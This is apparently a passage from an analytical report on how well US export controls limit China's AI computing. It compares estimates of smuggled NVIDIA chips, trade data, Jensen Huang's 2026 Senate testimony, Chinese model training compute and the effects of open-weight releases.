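The chip research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure. In November 2026, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips had ended up in China, excluding the chips NVIDIA designed to comply with the rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted this to "up to 1.5 million" chips, which implies one kilowatt each. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, and a B200 perhaps 2. On those assumptions, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1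 million H100s or 750,000 B200s, and the B200s would equal 1.9 million H100s in computing power.

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Patel and colleagues | Up to November 2026 | 1.1–1.9 million, converted from 1.5 gigawatts | Not given |

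These estimates are not independent. The first comes from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). ChinaTalk used that estimate as its figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modeled its count of dealers on it. SemiAnalysis calculated its figure with a model of chip production and deliveries that it sells to subscribers, so most outsiders can't check the result.

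### What trade statistics can show

SemiAnalysis has published some of its evidence. Nanos and colleagues note that China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports exporting to China. They call such statistics "infallible", but they also explain why a large gap would exist without any smuggling. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent. If a server goes legally from Taiwan to Malaysia and later to China, China records an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan records an export to Malaysia.

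The average price of the servers is more revealing. The same customs code covers ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China, but servers shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, and the average rose sharply in 2026. Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much. Some of the shipments could still be lawful, since licensed AI servers are also expensive and an average price doesn't identify the chips inside.

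Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Either false declarations or sales through a dealer in a third country could explain the $3.2 billion difference, which would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case.

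Trade figures can also miss chips completely. According to AEI, the United States accounts for about a quarter of the world economy but reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, when world chip exports were about $800 billion. Many chips enter the country inside phones, computers and other goods. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates smuggling networks, counted only chips explicitly named in trade records and other documents over six months, and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

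### Huang's testimony

Jensen Huang long denied that smugglers were getting NVIDIA's advanced chips into China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling. He said he had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed, and that NVIDIA stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

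Huang had strong reasons not to admit that smuggling takes place, so his admission is good evidence that it does, though it reveals little about the amount. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) gives no number of smuggled chips and says he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), he also maintained that NVIDIA had complied with the controls. That could be true even if smuggling takes place, because a company can follow the rules and still sell to a customer who breaks them.

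Researchers have also found signs of Blackwell chip use in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). But until November, Chinese developers could legally rent Blackwells abroad, so these signs do not show that the chips were in China.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best publicly available American models, a small gap for a country with about a seventh of America's computing power. Western commentators describe Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as close to the frontier. American laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released.

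The commercial gap is much wider. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Serving paying customers takes a lot of computing, so a shortage of it may explain part of the gap, but lower prices and weaker demand in China would also reduce revenue.

Chinese developers have shown that they can train a large model without NVIDIA. Meituan, a food delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, finds this technically plausible. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, and Meituan trained it on about 35 trillion tokens. A standard approximation gives the number of operations as

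6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10^25

Cunningham estimates that the chips could do this in about 33 days. The finished model performs at the level of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best American models.

Kimi K3 probably took a little more than twice as many operations. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips would need about 49 days for a run of that size, while the same number of NVIDIA's GB300s could in theory finish in about five. The final run may use only a fifth of a project's computing, with the rest going to experiments and further training. If the whole project took five times as long as the final run, it would occupy the Huawei chips for eight months and the NVIDIA chips for less than one. A developer with slower chips can therefore match a given model but still fall behind, because it can test fewer ideas each year.

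### What developers say about shortages

According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwells. Cunningham thinks the comparison is fair for running models but overrates Huawei's chips for training, where one GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends.

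DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, but the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make, TechNode (2026) reports. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce only about 320,000 this year, so the order would take about half of them. DeepSeek intends to use the chips to run models and has no plans to train on them.

Meituan said that memory was the main bottleneck in training LongCat. It therefore designed the model with a form of attention that uses less of the text at each step and a large table that replaces some calculation with memory look-ups.

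These companies have some reason to exaggerate a shortage, since a good model looks more impressive if they built it with poor equipment. Their behavior is stronger evidence of a shortage than their statements. Cunningham reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to reserve NVIDIA chips for their most important training runs, and ChinaTalk has heard many accounts of Chinese customers pressing small foreign cloud companies for capacity. Chinese companies would be unlikely to do either if they had enough good chips at home.

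### The spread of open-weight models

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that developers in the United States and China quickly adopted Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and that researchers in the two countries use or discuss them at similar rates. American patents almost never mention these models, which may reflect lawyers' caution more than lack of use.

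Jin and colleagues also looked at how often developers copied software projects related to language models around the time of major American policy decisions. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for those associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The increase was largest around export controls that affected computing power.

This is consistent with the controls pushing Chinese developers towards open models, but the timing makes it hard to be sure. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls, and interest in language models would have surged even without the controls. Beijing had also promoted open collaboration since 2015.

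A shortage of chips may still make publishing a model's weights more attractive to Chinese companies. Other people can then run the model on their own hardware, so the company can win users without having enough chips to serve them all. Chinese models could therefore be widely used even if the controls do limit Chinese computing. That would disappoint American officials who want the world to rely on American AI, but that aim is different from denying China a capability.

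### Has scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient?

CSIS's *Limits of Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls set China back only briefly and encouraged it to find its own solutions. Its main AI example is DeepSeek's R1, a January 2025 model that roughly matched leading American models with fewer resources. There is some evidence that scarcity has changed research priorities. Jin and colleagues found that after 2022 China focused relatively more on methods that need less computing power, such as compressing models and adapting them efficiently.

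Companies want to save computing when chips are scarce, but those with plenty of chips also want to, because it lowers their bills. Jin and colleagues cite a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell more than 280-fold in under two years.

Supporters of the controls reply that efficient methods also help the side with more chips. Suppose the United States has seven units of computing and China has one, and a Chinese laboratory publishes a method that triples what each unit can do. The United States then has the equivalent of 21 units and China three, so the ratio hasn't changed. China would have narrowed the gap only by keeping the method secret, but its developers publish a great deal.

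The reply is strong if the controls aim to keep a lead, but much weaker if they aim to deny China a particular capability. Suppose a dangerous military system takes three units to build. China could not build it before the discovery but can afterwards, no matter how far ahead the United States is. Some methods also help weak hardware more than strong hardware. For example, a technique that makes up for slow links is worth little to a developer whose links are already fast.

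### Military effects

Very little public evidence shows whether the controls have held back China's armed forces, BIS's main stated concern in 2022. The ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates of chip numbers do not separate military users from civilian ones.

At Huang's Senate Banking Committee hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had not met a single American who wanted China's military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Tim Scott's opening statement cited reports of diverted chips and of Chinese developers using chips in Southeast Asia, but gave no example of military use. Intelligence agencies may know much more than they can say in public.

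A national shortage of AI computing is also poor evidence that the military is short of it. If the armed forces needed 1% of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates are in China, or 18,000, Beijing could give them priority, and civilian companies would bear nearly all of the shortage. The controls would restrict the armed forces more if they needed frontier models that only civilian companies could build, or enough computing to run AI across the whole military. Sullivan's claim that civilian breakthroughs go straight to the security services makes the first need plausible, but it doesn't show how much the controls have reduced these transfers.

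### What China would have had without the controls

Measuring the effect of the controls requires comparing China's computing power with what it would have been without them. Suppose Chinese companies had bought 15% of NVIDIA's output in 2026 (an invented share). That would have given them about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, compared with only 1.6 million from all sources in the rough tally above. But they would have bought fewer Huawei chips, and might not have needed to rent or smuggle as many. Demand for AI chips also exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so many of the extra chips would otherwise have gone to American buyers. The controls may therefore have increased American computing power as well as reducing China's.

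Beijing's own restrictions on NVIDIA's chips complicate the comparison further. Their effects count as effects of the American controls only if Beijing imposed them because of those controls, and it might have kept the chips out anyway to protect Huawei.

The effect of closing one source also depends on what else is available. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, studies the release of AI models, but its mathematics works for chips too. If several independent sources could each supply a buyer at a constant rate, the average wait is

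1 ÷ (sum of the rates)

Suppose a Chinese developer could expect to get suitable clusters at a rate of 2 a year from legal purchase, 1 a year from renting, and 0.5 a year each from Chinese chips and smuggling. Together the four sources provide 4 a year, so the average wait for one is three months. Banning purchases raises the wait to six months, and banning renting too raises it to a year. The second ban adds twice as much delay as the first, although renting provided clusters at half the rate of purchase. This would make the November 2026 rule more important than the number of rented chips suggests. In practice the delay would be shorter, because buyers who lose one source will put more effort into the others.

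DeepSeek trained R1 with H800s, which only the first version of the controls allowed, so R1 is little evidence of how well the later versions work. Because chips last for years and models take months to build, a good Chinese model in 2026 may depend heavily on chips bought in 2023.

Stockpiles also delay the effects of the memory controls. Huawei should produce just under 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA this year, while its foreign memory lasts. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028 if it has only Chinese-made memory.

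Whether that is soon enough depends partly on how fast AI advances. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* argues that controls could give the United States a real advantage if transformative AI arrives within two or three years, but would backfire if it takes a decade and China learns to make its own advanced chips in the meantime.
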